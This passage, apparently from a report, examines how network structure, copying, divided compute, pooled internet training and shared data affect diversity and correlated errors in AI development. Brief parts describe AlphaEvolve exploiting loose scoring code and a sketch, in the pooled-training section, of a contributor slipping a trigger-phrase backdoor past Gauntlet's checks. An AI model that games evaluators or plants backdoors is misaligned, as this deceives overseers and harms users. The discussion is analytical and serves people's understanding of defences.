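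The average is the more surprising of the two, because sparse networks are supposed to find better solutions but spread them poorly, which should hurt the average member. In these competitions, the better discoveries more than made up for the slower spread. It probably helped that participants adopted a solution only if it scored higher than their own.

### What people copy, and when

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, argue that this detail explains much of the disagreement. They simulated 100 agents working for 200 steps on strings of 15 digits, with K = 0 or K = 7, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. They compared two copying rules on ten networks, including the eight from Mason and Watts.

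Suppose an agent looks at three contacts. Two have solution A, which scores 60, and one has solution B, which scores 70. Under the "best member" rule the agent considers B, and under the "conformity" rule it considers A, because A is more common. Under both rules, it switches only if the solution it considers scores higher than its own. Otherwise, it tries changing one digit of its own solution.

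On rugged problems, agents that followed the best member did better in inefficient networks, which matches Lazer and Friedman's results, while agents that followed the majority did better in efficient networks, which matches Mason and Watts's. Barkoczi and Galesic note that participants in Mason and Watts's experiment were disproportionately likely to copy a solution if two or three of their contacts had it. In every network, agents that followed the majority in a sample of three also did better than agents that followed the best member. Following the majority in a sample of three slows copying enough to keep several solutions in use, but still lets good solutions spread.

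Following the crowd preserves variety because a much better new solution has few copies at first, so conformists don't all switch to it, and many keep improving their own. Groups did worst when the network and the copying rule both encouraged quick agreement, or when both discouraged it. On simple problems, following the best member was fastest and did no harm.

Public leaderboards make AI developers resemble the groups that got stuck, because everyone can see the same ranking and many choose the model at the top. Developers also pick models because other people use them, which is closer to conformity. But Barkoczi and Galesic's agents switched to the popular choice only after checking that it was better than their own. Downloading a popular base model without that check is a different and riskier way of following the crowd.

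*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models agents that can either copy another's solution or combine their perspectives to reach solutions that neither could find alone. Sparse networks led to better results when agents mostly copied, and dense networks did when they mostly collaborated. Collaboration improved the group's best solution, while copying raised the average quality of solutions.

The model also lets agents collaborate for the first k of ten rounds and copy for the rest. *Copy or collaborate?* reports that when agents collaborated for even one round before copying, the fully connected network beat the line network on both the best and the average solution. So contact between groups need not be harmful in itself, but it does harm when groups drop their own approach for another's too early.

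An experiment published in 2018 by Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer supports the point about timing. People in groups of three looked for the shortest route through a set of cities. Some saw their partners' routes all the time, some never did, and some saw them only at intervals. The people with intermittent contact found the best route about as often as people working alone, and their average routes were about as good as those of people in constant contact. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a related 2020 finding that networks which become denser over time can outperform any fixed network. This result is more useful for AI policy than a ranking of networks, because the publication schedule is easier to change than the number of developers.

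In an earlier study, *Facts and Figuring*, the same three researchers (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) varied the networks of 16 people who had to gather clues and interpret them. Dense clusters, in which a person's contacts also know one another, led people to collect more varied information but come up with less varied theories. AI developers might therefore gain from reporting failed tests and strange behaviour to everyone immediately, even if they wait longer to share their training methods. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment did not involve building models.

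### When early results mislead everyone

In 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman described another way sharing can do harm, even without a rugged landscape. In his simulations, scientists choose between an established treatment and a new one, not knowing that the new one is slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever treatment looks better so far and learns from their own results and those of colleagues in the network.

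A treatment nobody uses produces no more evidence, so if a few early trials of the new treatment go badly by chance and every scientist sees them, they may all abandon it for good. When each scientist sees only a few colleagues' results, some never learn of the bad trials and keep testing, and their data can eventually persuade the others to try the treatment again. In Zollman's simulations, scientists arranged in a ring settled on the better treatment more reliably than scientists who saw everyone's results, but they took longer.

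Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor objected in 2017 that this holds only in a narrow range of cases. They ran the model with many other settings and found that sparse communication helped when learning was especially hard, with few scientists, small trials and treatments that barely differed. In other cases, scientists who shared everything were about as reliable and agreed sooner.

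Trial size matters so much because small trials give misleading results far more often than large ones. Suppose the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 51%. In a trial of 100 patients, the new treatment will succeed in fewer than half of them about 38% of the time, which makes it look worse than the old one. In a trial of 10,000 patients, that happens only about 2% of the time, so there are few misleading results to protect anyone from.

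Benchmarks work the same way. If a new training method raises accuracy from 50% to 51%, the gain will often be undetectable on a test of 100 questions but rarely on a test of 10,000. In much of AI development, a larger test would therefore solve Zollman's problem with fewer resources than separating the developers would. Chance results are harder to rule out in training runs, because a developer can't afford to repeat a huge one many times, and a promising architecture may get one unlucky trial. A larger test also won't help if it measures the wrong thing.

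### Groups of AI agents

Most of this research was about people or simple rules meant to represent them. Developers now use language models for some of their research, which raises the question of whether groups of models behave the same way. In a July 2026 study, He and colleagues had language models play the Mason and Watts game.

Sixteen copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, searched a grid of 101 by 101 squares for 15 rounds. Each square had a hidden payoff from 0 to 100, and only one had 100. Each round, every copy saw its own past choices and payoffs and those of three neighbours. Each kind of agent played 60 new maps, spread over three levels of difficulty, on each of the original eight networks, for a total of 480 games.

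For comparison, they also built search programs that use Bayesian optimisation. Each program fitted a statistical model to all the payoffs it had seen and predicted a likely payoff μ and an uncertainty σ for every square. One version chose the square with the highest μ + κσ, where a high κ gives uncertainty more weight and so sends the program to unexplored areas. The other chose the square with the largest expected improvement on the best payoff seen so far.

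Without further instructions, the language models chose the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves. Sixteen searchers therefore examined the same square and had no new information to share. In a second condition, the researchers added one sentence to the first round's prompt, telling each copy to start at a random point.

| Searchers | Average payoff in the last round | Games in which someone reached 99 or more | Choices close to a neighbour's last one | Points lost per extra step of distance |
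|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian programs | 97–100 | 91–99% | 74–75% | 0.99–1.26 |
| Language models told to start at random | 93–97 | 62–76% | 86% | 1.37 |
| Language models by default | 84–91 | 25–54% | 77% | 0.41 (not significant) |
| People, on different maps | Not comparable | Not comparable | 54% | 4.65 |

The extra sentence raised the average payoff over the whole game by 9.44 points. Choosing the best network instead of the worst raised it by less than 3. Shorter paths helped the randomised models and the Bayesian programs, as they had helped people, but this advantage was gone by the last round. Harder maps didn't reverse the advantage, although Lazer and Friedman's theory predicts that they should.

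The networks mattered so little partly because the agents soon became similar. By the last round, two agents were on average only 2 to 3 squares apart, compared with 10 for people. The correlation between copying more and earning more was also weaker for the default language models, at 0.25, compared with 0.69 for people and close to 0.9 for the Bayesian programs. He and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models copied a neighbour's position without much regard to how well the neighbour had done.

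The study used one model, one basic prompt and one kind of problem, and newer models might spread out without being told to. He and his colleagues also say that the habit of starting in the centre may be specific to this set-up. Still, the first move clearly shows that separate agents aren't necessarily independent. None of the 16 copies had seen another's choice, so hiding their results from one another would not have made their first moves differ.

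Research ideas, unlike a map, usually have no correct answer. In April 2026, Chen, Tong and colleagues studied this more open-ended case in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Groups of AI agents, mostly running on DeepSeek-V3, discussed a research topic and wrote a proposal. For each arrangement of agents, the researchers ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics, producing 1,000 proposals.

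They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different ideas a set contains. If 50 proposals all reword one idea, the score is 1. If they fall into five equally large and unrelated groups, it is 5. Software first rates how similar each pair of proposals is and arranges the ratings in a grid. The score is then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the grid's eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1. In the example with five groups, five of them equal 0.2 and the rest are 0. When five experts compared pairs of sets by eye, they agreed with the score 87% of the time.

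When Chen and colleagues increased the number of agents from three to seven, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total score rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

How the agents worked together made a larger difference. Groups of agents playing junior researchers, with nobody in charge, scored 8.08 for variety, while groups playing experts from different fields scored only 4.65 despite their mix of fields. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower score to the combination of expertise and hierarchy. When all the agents met as equals, those playing senior researchers produced more varied ideas than those playing juniors.

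They also tried keeping agents apart for part of the discussion. When each agent wrote down its ideas before seeing anyone else's, the discussion began with the most variety. When the researchers split the agents into subgroups, variety recovered midway through and the agents kept criticising one another's ideas for longer. These results agree with the experiments on people, but did not hold for every model. With o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, subgroups seemed to reduce variety, though the comparison also changed the roles the agents played. GPT-5.1 produced a narrow range of ideas however the researchers arranged the discussion.

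The less varied groups wrote slightly better proposals by the study's own measure. The experts from different fields averaged 8.50 out of 10 for quality, and the juniors averaged 7.88. However, DeepSeek-V3 gave these scores, mostly to proposals written by copies of itself, and nobody carried out the research to see which ideas worked. A more varied set with a slightly lower average can be better if only the best idea matters, but the lower average is a disadvantage if someone has to examine every proposal.

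### Islands with an automatic checker

Program search systems do test the ideas they generate. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in December 2023, looks for computer programs that solve mathematical problems. A language model writes a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores it, and the system stores the program if it works. The system then gives the language model a couple of stored programs, usually good ones, and prompts it to write a better one.

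FunSearch divides its stored programs into islands (ten in the published code) and gives the model programs from only one island at a time, so each island develops separately. Every four hours, it ranks the islands by their best program, empties the worst five, and restarts each with a copy of the best program from one of the surviving islands. Good programs therefore spread between islands only at these resets, and a weak island can keep developing separately until the next one.

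The drawback of the replacement is that the ten islands descend from at most five after the first reset, and will probably all descend from one after enough resets. It can also remove islands that would have improved later, like the small *E. coli* populations that started slowly and ended up ahead of every large one.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points on a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, it found one with 512 points; the largest previously known had 496. A computer can verify this by checking all of the roughly 22 million groups of three points, regardless of who or what proposed the set.

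AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extends the method to whole files of code. Its database is based partly on the island method and partly on MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind, so an unusual program can survive without beating the overall best. Among other results, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. ShinkaEvolve, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released later that year, also divides its programs among islands and occasionally copies some from one island to another.

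These successes don't show how much the islands contributed. Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve with one component removed at a time, including the reuse of earlier programs, the background information in the prompts and the larger language model. Performance fell each time. But removing the reuse of earlier programs removes the whole evolutionary process, including the islands. Measuring the effect of the islands alone would require running the same search with the same number of attempts, but with all the programs in one pool.

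Jörg Lässig and Dirk Sudholt made that comparison mathematically in 2010 for a simpler kind of evolutionary search. They constructed a problem that islands with occasional migration solve in a reasonable time. A single pool, or islands that never exchange anything, would almost certainly need time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. This proves that both the islands and the migration can be essential, which fits the population model with seven groups. But they designed the problem to have this property, so the result is little evidence of how common such problems are.

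Program search depends above all on its evaluator, which rejects useless or broken programs before they spread. The language model can therefore write thousands of them with little harm. Adding islands produces more failures without producing more unverified changes. Unlike Harris's model, the cap set problem involves nobody who could be misled.

Even here, people have to write the checker carefully. In 2025, the mathematicians Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on dozens of problems and found that it was very good at exploiting weaknesses in their scoring code. If the code was too loose a check on approximate answers, for example, the search produced answers that scored well without solving the intended problem. The mathematicians could see what was wrong with such an answer and tighten the code.

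Most AI development has no checker this good, though some tasks come close. An engineer can measure whether new code runs faster and gives the same output, and AlphaEvolve has sped up some of the code Google uses to train its models. But no program can establish that a fine-tuned model will refuse dangerous requests however they are worded, or that it will give sound medical advice to patients unlike those in the test. A hundred developers each improving a model on one benchmark are like a hundred islands whose evaluator checks only part of the problem. Adding developers then speeds up the search for anything that raises the benchmark score, including ways to exploit its loopholes.

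### From small tasks to whole companies

The advice to delay copying has the widest support. Simulated agents, people looking for short routes, and language models writing proposals all did better in some respect when they developed their own ideas before adopting others'. Researchers in companies probably would too, since the temptation to copy a visible leader is at least as strong when careers and funding depend on results. A single company could also delay copying by letting two teams work for six months before they compare scores.

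Variety also depends on how exactly people copy one another. People in Mason and Watts's experiment copied roughly, and He and colleagues, following the original paper, give this as a reason why fast-spreading information didn't eliminate variety. Closed laboratories also copy one another inexactly. They read a paper or hire someone, then rebuild the idea with their own data and code, which never produces quite the same result. Developers of open-weight models can copy a model exactly, as the agents in Lazer and Friedman's simulation copied solutions. The risk that everyone settles on one solution may therefore be greater among thousands of small open-weight developers than among five large companies.

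The experiments are a poor guide to what is lost when AI development is divided. A participant with three contacts had as many guesses as one with fifteen, so removing links didn't reduce anyone's resources. But when a company splits into ten, each part can run only smaller experiments, and some experiments become impossible.

The experiments also didn't measure harm. Participants saw the true payoff of every solution they copied, and the worst that could happen was a low score. No one could copy a high-scoring solution that later turned out to have a dangerous flaw. Even the studies with the strongest results in favour of sparse networks, such as the data-science competitions, are therefore evidence only that separate groups may find better solutions, and they don't show whether anyone would notice the bad ones.

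## What is lost when computing power and talent are split

If ten developers share the computing power that one developer would have had, each must train a smaller model on less text. Researchers can predict fairly well how much worse that model will be.

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, and the loss measures how bad the predictions are. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula, or scaling law, to their losses:

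L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, a and b from real training runs. The first fraction is the extra loss from too few weights, the second is the extra loss from too little text, and their sum is the reducible loss.

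### Ten small runs or one large one

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that DeepMind's constants fitted the data poorly, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. The most recent estimates come from *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), which used a grid of 134 models trained at Meta. For the formula above, they are E = 1.75, A = 500, B = 710, a = 0.34 and b = 0.31.

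Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, so the budget is roughly C = 6 × N × D, and a developer has to choose between more weights and more text. With the best balance, N grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)) and D in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)). Both fractions then shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)). With Meta's constants:

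ab ÷ (a + b) = (0.34 × 0.31) ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.162

10^0.162 ≈ 1.45

A developer with a tenth of the budget therefore has about 45% more reducible loss. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, the increase is 51%.

Suppose one developer has 10²² operations for training. Its best choice is a model with about 9 billion weights trained on 190 billion tokens, which has a reducible loss of 0.43. Ten developers with 10²¹ operations each would do best with about 3 billion weights and 56 billion tokens, for a reducible loss of 0.63. The total loss rises from 2.18 to 2.38, so each small model typically assigns the correct next token a probability about a fifth lower than the large model does.

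Videau and colleagues think it is wrong to treat weights and text separately in the formula, because extra weights help more when there is more text to learn from. They raise the sum of the two fractions to a power, which they estimate at 0.31, and re-estimate the other constants. This reduced the average error on their largest test runs from 5.2% to 0.7%. Under the new formula, splitting the budget raises the reducible loss by only 27%, but more of the loss is reducible, so the total in the example rises by about 0.26 instead of 0.20. The change in total loss is the safer figure because nobody has trained these models far enough to see where the loss stops falling.

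Splitting the frontier's computing power equally among ten developers would leave each with roughly what the frontier had 17 months earlier. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the computing power used in frontier training has recently grown about fivefold a year. To make up for the split, one of the ten developers would have to find a method that needs only a tenth of the computing power, and the others would have to adopt it.

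Splitting up the staff has a drawback too, because every large training run needs people who can keep it going. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, recount that when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Ten developers would each need a team able to handle such interruptions, although smaller runs fail less often.

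### What a small group can afford

Much of the work that follows base training takes little computing power by comparison. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-weight model that was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, then turned into a chatbot with only 14.8 billion more, or 1.3% as many. Quantisation often requires no further training.

Ordinary testing takes even less computing power. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for every token, so a test with 10,000 questions of 1,000 tokens each would need about three millionths of the operations used to train the model. Tests in which a model works for hours as an agent need more. Small groups can also repeat other people's research more easily than before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can rerun a published study from its code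 and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the benchmark fifteen months later.

Small runs can be used to predict the loss of some large ones. Videau and colleagues fitted their formula to small runs totaling 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and predicted the loss of models trained with about 10²² operations to within 1.2% on average. A group that can't afford a large run can therefore estimate whether a new method would be worth one. But somebody still has to pay for the large run, and nobody can tell from a predicted loss how the finished model will behave.

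### Where better methods came from

Small groups would matter more if better methods mostly worked for models of any size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more computing power each model then needed. Most improvements had reduced the computing power needed by less than half. Together, the improvements they tested made small models 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time.

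Gundlach and colleagues got a different result when they compared designs at several sizes. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach a modest loss, but 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending this trend to 2023 computing budgets gives a factor of 352. A better balance between weights and text multiplies the gain by 3.7, and everything else they counted multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,400. The first two gains, which grow with size, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold gain counts equally. For a tiny budget of 10¹⁶ operations, they estimated a total gain of only about 20 times.

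The direction of the result is more convincing than the figure of 88%. The researchers' largest Transformer had only 29 million weights, so they had to extrapolate a long way, and they did not test improvements in training data. Their study also covers only the years up to 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

The pattern also has another possible explanation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because budgets were growing and they were looking for such methods. A field of small developers might look harder for methods that help small models, but the historical record doesn't show how many of those there are to find.

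Researchers don't always need large-scale computing to discover a method that brings gains at large scale. The Google researchers who invented the Transformer in 2017 trained their larger version in three and a half days on one machine with eight chips. Several of the smaller improvements in Gundlach's modern Transformer came from outside the large laboratories. Two academics in Edinburgh devised its way of keeping numbers in a stable range, and a small company in Shenzhen devised its way of marking the position of each word.

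OpenAI researchers misjudged the best balance between model size and amount of training text in 2020, partly because their models were too small. DeepMind needed hundreds of runs, with models of up to 16 billion weights, to correct the error. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods could do worse than existing ones in small models but better in large ones. A small developer would probably drop such a method, because testing it at the sizes where it does better would be beyond its budget.

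Small developers also depend on large ones to publish their methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) considers how models built on small budgets might catch up, and assumes at first that every developer benefits from better methods. If leading companies keep theirs secret, catching up could take much longer, though it would still happen eventually if some progress remained public.

### DeepSeek under export controls

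DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the best-known example of a developer that seems to have found different solutions because it had to. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with much slower links between chips, made for the Chinese market.

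Some of V3's design follows from those slow links. V3 is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of its many specialised parts. DeepSeek's engineers limited how many machines each token could visit and avoided a common technique that splits every layer across several chips. Avraham and colleagues attribute both choices to the reduced bandwidth.

DeepSeek's other ideas had less to do with the H800. It compressed the record that a model keeps of earlier text, which makes long conversations cheaper to run. It also simplified reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by having its attempts scored. DeepSeek had the model answer the same question several times and compared each score with the group's average, instead of training a second model to estimate how good each answer should be. Every developer wants lower costs, so a richer company could have come up with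 either idea.

DeepSeek borrowed most of the rest. Google researchers had developed both the Transformer and large mixtures of experts, and Meta researchers had published the idea of training a model to predict several tokens at once. Four months before DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, OpenAI had shown that training a model to reason at length worked, though it kept most of the details secret. DeepSeek was separate enough to make its own engineering choices, but it drew on other developers' published research.

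DeepSeek was not small either. The widely cited $5.6 million covers only renting 2,048 chips for V3's final training, and DeepSeek's technical report excludes earlier research and experiments from that figure. High-Flyer had already built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, though DeepSeek never confirmed this. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. That is more than half of Epoch AI's estimate for training Kimi K2.5.

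DeepSeek's example therefore supports a narrower claim than people often draw from it. A large, well-funded developer under an unusual constraint solved some problems differently, and others could use the solutions because it published them. Moonshot, for example, based the architecture of Kimi K2 closely on that of DeepSeek's V3. One success can't show how often constraints help, since developers that the same controls merely held back get much less attention.

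### Many teams inside one company

A large company can keep its data centres and still have separate teams try different approaches, and increasingly those teams consist of AI agents. According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The company can also watch them all in one place. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one decision in 47,000.

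The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a small example of parallel research. Anthropic gave nine Claude agents an open-ended safety problem and let them propose hypotheses, run experiments and share findings in a forum. In 800 hours of combined work, and for about $18,000 of computing, they closed 97% of the performance gap that the task set. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours, so they weren't necessarily better researchers, but the experiment shows that one company can buy many attempts cheaply, at least when it can measure progress.

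The usual reply is that teams with the same managers, budget and incentives won't try very different things. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, offer a way to think about this. In their model, a headquarters works with two local managers, and the question is who should own the assets, such as machines. Owning them gives a manager something to fall back on if headquarters disagrees, and so a stronger reason to put in effort. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

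λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs all the assets together, and α is the share of that effort's value that the manager could still obtain without headquarters. If α is 0.5, joint direction has to make effort more than 2.5 times as productive to satisfy the condition. If α is close to zero, almost any benefit from coordination is enough.

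A team that trains base models can do very little without its company's data centre, so its α is close to zero. A team that makes adapters could continue with a few rented chips. Under the model, large companies therefore have the advantage in base training, while independent groups have a better chance at modification.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also show that local ownership is better when local managers have knowledge they cannot pass on. They expect AI to weaken that advantage by recording and processing such knowledge centrally. But their model covers effort and output, not how many kinds of idea people try, so it can't establish that common management narrows research.

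Google's history gives some support to both sides. For years its parent company ran two largely separate AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and both made major discoveries. In April 2023, as competition from OpenAI grew, it merged them. A company can keep teams apart, but it can also merge them with one decision, and is most likely to do so when a rival is ahead. Independent developers face the same pressure to copy the leader, but no single manager can make them all do it at once.

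Anthropic's 30,000 agents are also much less varied than 30,000 people would be, because many of them run on the same few models. The sixteen language models showed a similar lack of variety when they all began their search in the centre of the map.

### Pooling computers over the internet

Small developers could avoid the losses from splitting up by training one large model together. The main obstacle is their slow internet connections. In ordinary training, the machines exchange corrections to the model's weights after every step. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 this way would take about 5,000 years over a typical home connection.

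DiLoCo, a variant of federated learning that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each contributor trains alone for many steps before the group averages the changes. Epoch AI reports that training for up to 500 steps between exchanges reduced traffic by a factor of up to 500 and did only slight harm.

Later methods also shrink each message. Lidin and colleagues used one called SparseLoCo, which sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, rounds them to two bits each, and saves the rest for later rounds. This makes the messages more than 146 times smaller. In their run, contributors trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged results in only 70 seconds.

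In both methods, every contributor's machine must hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. Avraham and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research instead divided a model into seven stages and gave each machine only one. They trained an 8.6-billion-weight model, Pluralis-8B, over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics chips. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during training.

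| Model | Reported | Weights | Training tokens | Approximate operations | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone with suitable hardware |

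Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind when they published it. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 of similar size, though it did worse on some other tests. Matching a 2023 model with fewer training tokens is an achievement, but Covenant-72B is still far from the frontier. Training it took about a twelfth of the operations that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4.

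By then, pooled runs had been growing about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, they would meet in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that pooled projects can find enough computers for that. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have supported a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, short of the 2025 frontier. Neither of the 2026 runs in the table suggests that the gap is closing quickly.

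Pooling also wastes some of the computing power it collects. Going from one contributor to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that factor to six for 10,000 contributors. Pluralis-8B processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional data centre would have with the same computing power.

Large companies can use the same methods. Kryś, Sharma and Egan, in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, therefore distinguish training by one company across several of its own sites from training by a community of contributors. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Better low-communication methods would help large companies as well as their small competitors.

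Contributors also have to trust one another's work. For Covenant-72B, a program called Gauntlet checked whether applying a sample of each round's contributions to the model lowered its loss on a small amount of text. If an update helped more with other text than with the text Gauntlet had assigned to its contributor, the contributor had probably copied someone else's work, so Gauntlet gave them a negative score. Gauntlet also kept a running ranking of contributors and scaled down unusually large updates. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round, and Gauntlet accepted updates from 16.9 of them. Participation was open to anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are very expensive.

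Pluralis relies more on controlling entry. A single program, the Authorizer, checks that each newcomer is running the approved software and assigns it a stage of the model to work on. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes that no training system had eliminated all central control by July 2025, and both of these later systems still depend on some kind of gatekeeper.

INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project by the company Prime Intellect, was easier because it started from an existing Qwen model and used reinforcement learning. More than 800 contributed machines helped generate attempts at problems whose answers software could score. Each machine also sent a compact fingerprint of its internal calculations so a checker could confirm that the machine had run the right model.

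These checks are good at catching lazy or broken contributions, but much weaker against a contributor who does the assigned work and also trains the model to write insecure code whenever a rare phrase appears. Such an update could still lower the loss on ordinary text, and Gauntlet's checks would then not reject it. Averaging it with sixteen others would dilute the hidden behaviour, but the contributor could add a little more in every round.

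## How much diversity remains when data and weights are shared

Contributors to a pooled training run work on one model by design, but developers who train their own models also share a great deal, mostly without planning to.

Separate developers all train on large parts of the public internet, so their models learn the same popular explanations and mistakes. Developers who can't afford to train a base model choose from a few open-weight families and inherit the original developer's mistakes. Many also train on other models' outputs. For example, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 to fine-tune several Qwen and Llama models, which made models from two separate families more like R1. Chatbot text is now common on the web, so developers can also train on other models' outputs by accident.

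Shared benchmarks can also make models more alike, though less obviously. If every developer drops the changes that lower a particular score, their models drift the same way even when they tried quite different changes. Methods converge too, since nearly every developer builds a Transformer and finishes it with preference training, which rewards the answers preferred by human raters or by models used in their place. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests web data, preference training and architecture as possible reasons why models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make similar forecasting errors.

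### What a hundred similar developers are worth

Errors are correlated when different models or developers make them on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Correlated errors matter because averaging several answers cancels only the errors that differ.

Suppose n developers each estimate the same quantity. Their errors have the same variance, σ², and the average correlation between two developers' errors is r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average estimate is then

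σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

For m fully independent developers it would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of developers:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

A hundred developers count as about 2 independent ones (100 ÷ 50.5) when r = 0.5, and about 9 (100 ÷ 10.9) when r = 0.1. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r.

The formula assumes that the developers are equally accurate and that somebody averages their answers with equal weight. It also needs a value of r specific to the task, since two models can make similar mistakes in law and different ones in chemistry.

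Only the best result counts in a search, so averaging is the wrong model. Suppose each developer's result is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, both following a bell curve. The best of a hundred developers with r = 0.5 will then be as good, on average, as the best of about 16 independent ones. With r = 0.1, the figure is about 70. Similarity therefore weakens a divided field much less when it is looking for improvements than when it relies on many opinions to cancel out mistakes. The bell curve is a generous assumption because it gives every developer some chance of an unusual result, but the sixteen language models that all started in the centre of the map had almost none.

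Copies of one model are the extreme case. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten AI agents bet on the answers to 50 questions. When all ten ran on the same model, their errors had an average correlation of 0.68, which made them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. That number ranged from 1.2 forecasters with a Mistral model to 1.6 with a Llama model. The market of ten got 67.6% of the questions right and a single agent got 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

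*The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that models from different companies aren't much more independent. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. But this measure probably overstates how alike they are. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who reasoned separately and both said 50% would have the same error. Part of the correlation therefore reflects how hard the events were to predict.

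### Making the same mistakes

Multiple-choice tests give a clearer view, because a model can be wrong in several ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer. It was 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where random choice would give 13%, and 60% on HELM, where it would give 33%. (These percentages are not the r in the formula, so they can't be converted into an effective number.)

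Most of the similarity between models seems to come from things that nearly all developers share, rather than from a common company or architecture. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company raised two models' agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Two models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time.

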